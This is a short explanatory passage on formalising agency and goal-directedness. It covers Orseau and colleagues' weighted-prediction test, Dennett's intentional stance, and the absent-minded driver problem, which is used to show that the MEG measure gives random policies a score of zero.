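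The theorem rules out defining an agent as anything that is optimal for some goal, but Orseau and colleagues don't use that definition. They test which of two weighted lists predicts the behaviour better, and an imagined environment made to fit one policy would get little weight on a sensible list. The theorem shows that the result depends heavily on those weights, but not that every choice of weights is equally good. The blind device in the corridor showed the same dependence, because both lists made the same predictions and the posterior therefore never moved from the prior. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* concedes that its framework leaves out Dennett's central point, that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others. It predicts that explaining a real system's behaviour by a belief that it must act exactly as it does will rarely, if ever, be fruitful.

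Limits on what a system can compute or remember may be part of the answer, though *Formalising the intentional stance 1* says it has only begun to consider them. Its example is the absent-minded driver, a problem from decision theory. In one version, a driver must take the second exit from a motorway to get home but can't remember whether they have already passed the first. A driver who always exits will leave at the first exit, and one who always drives on will miss both. The best rule is to flip a coin at each exit, which gets the driver home a quarter of the time. MEG gives every policy that chooses uniformly at random a score of 0, so this driver would appear to have no goal, even though nobody with the same memory could get home more often.
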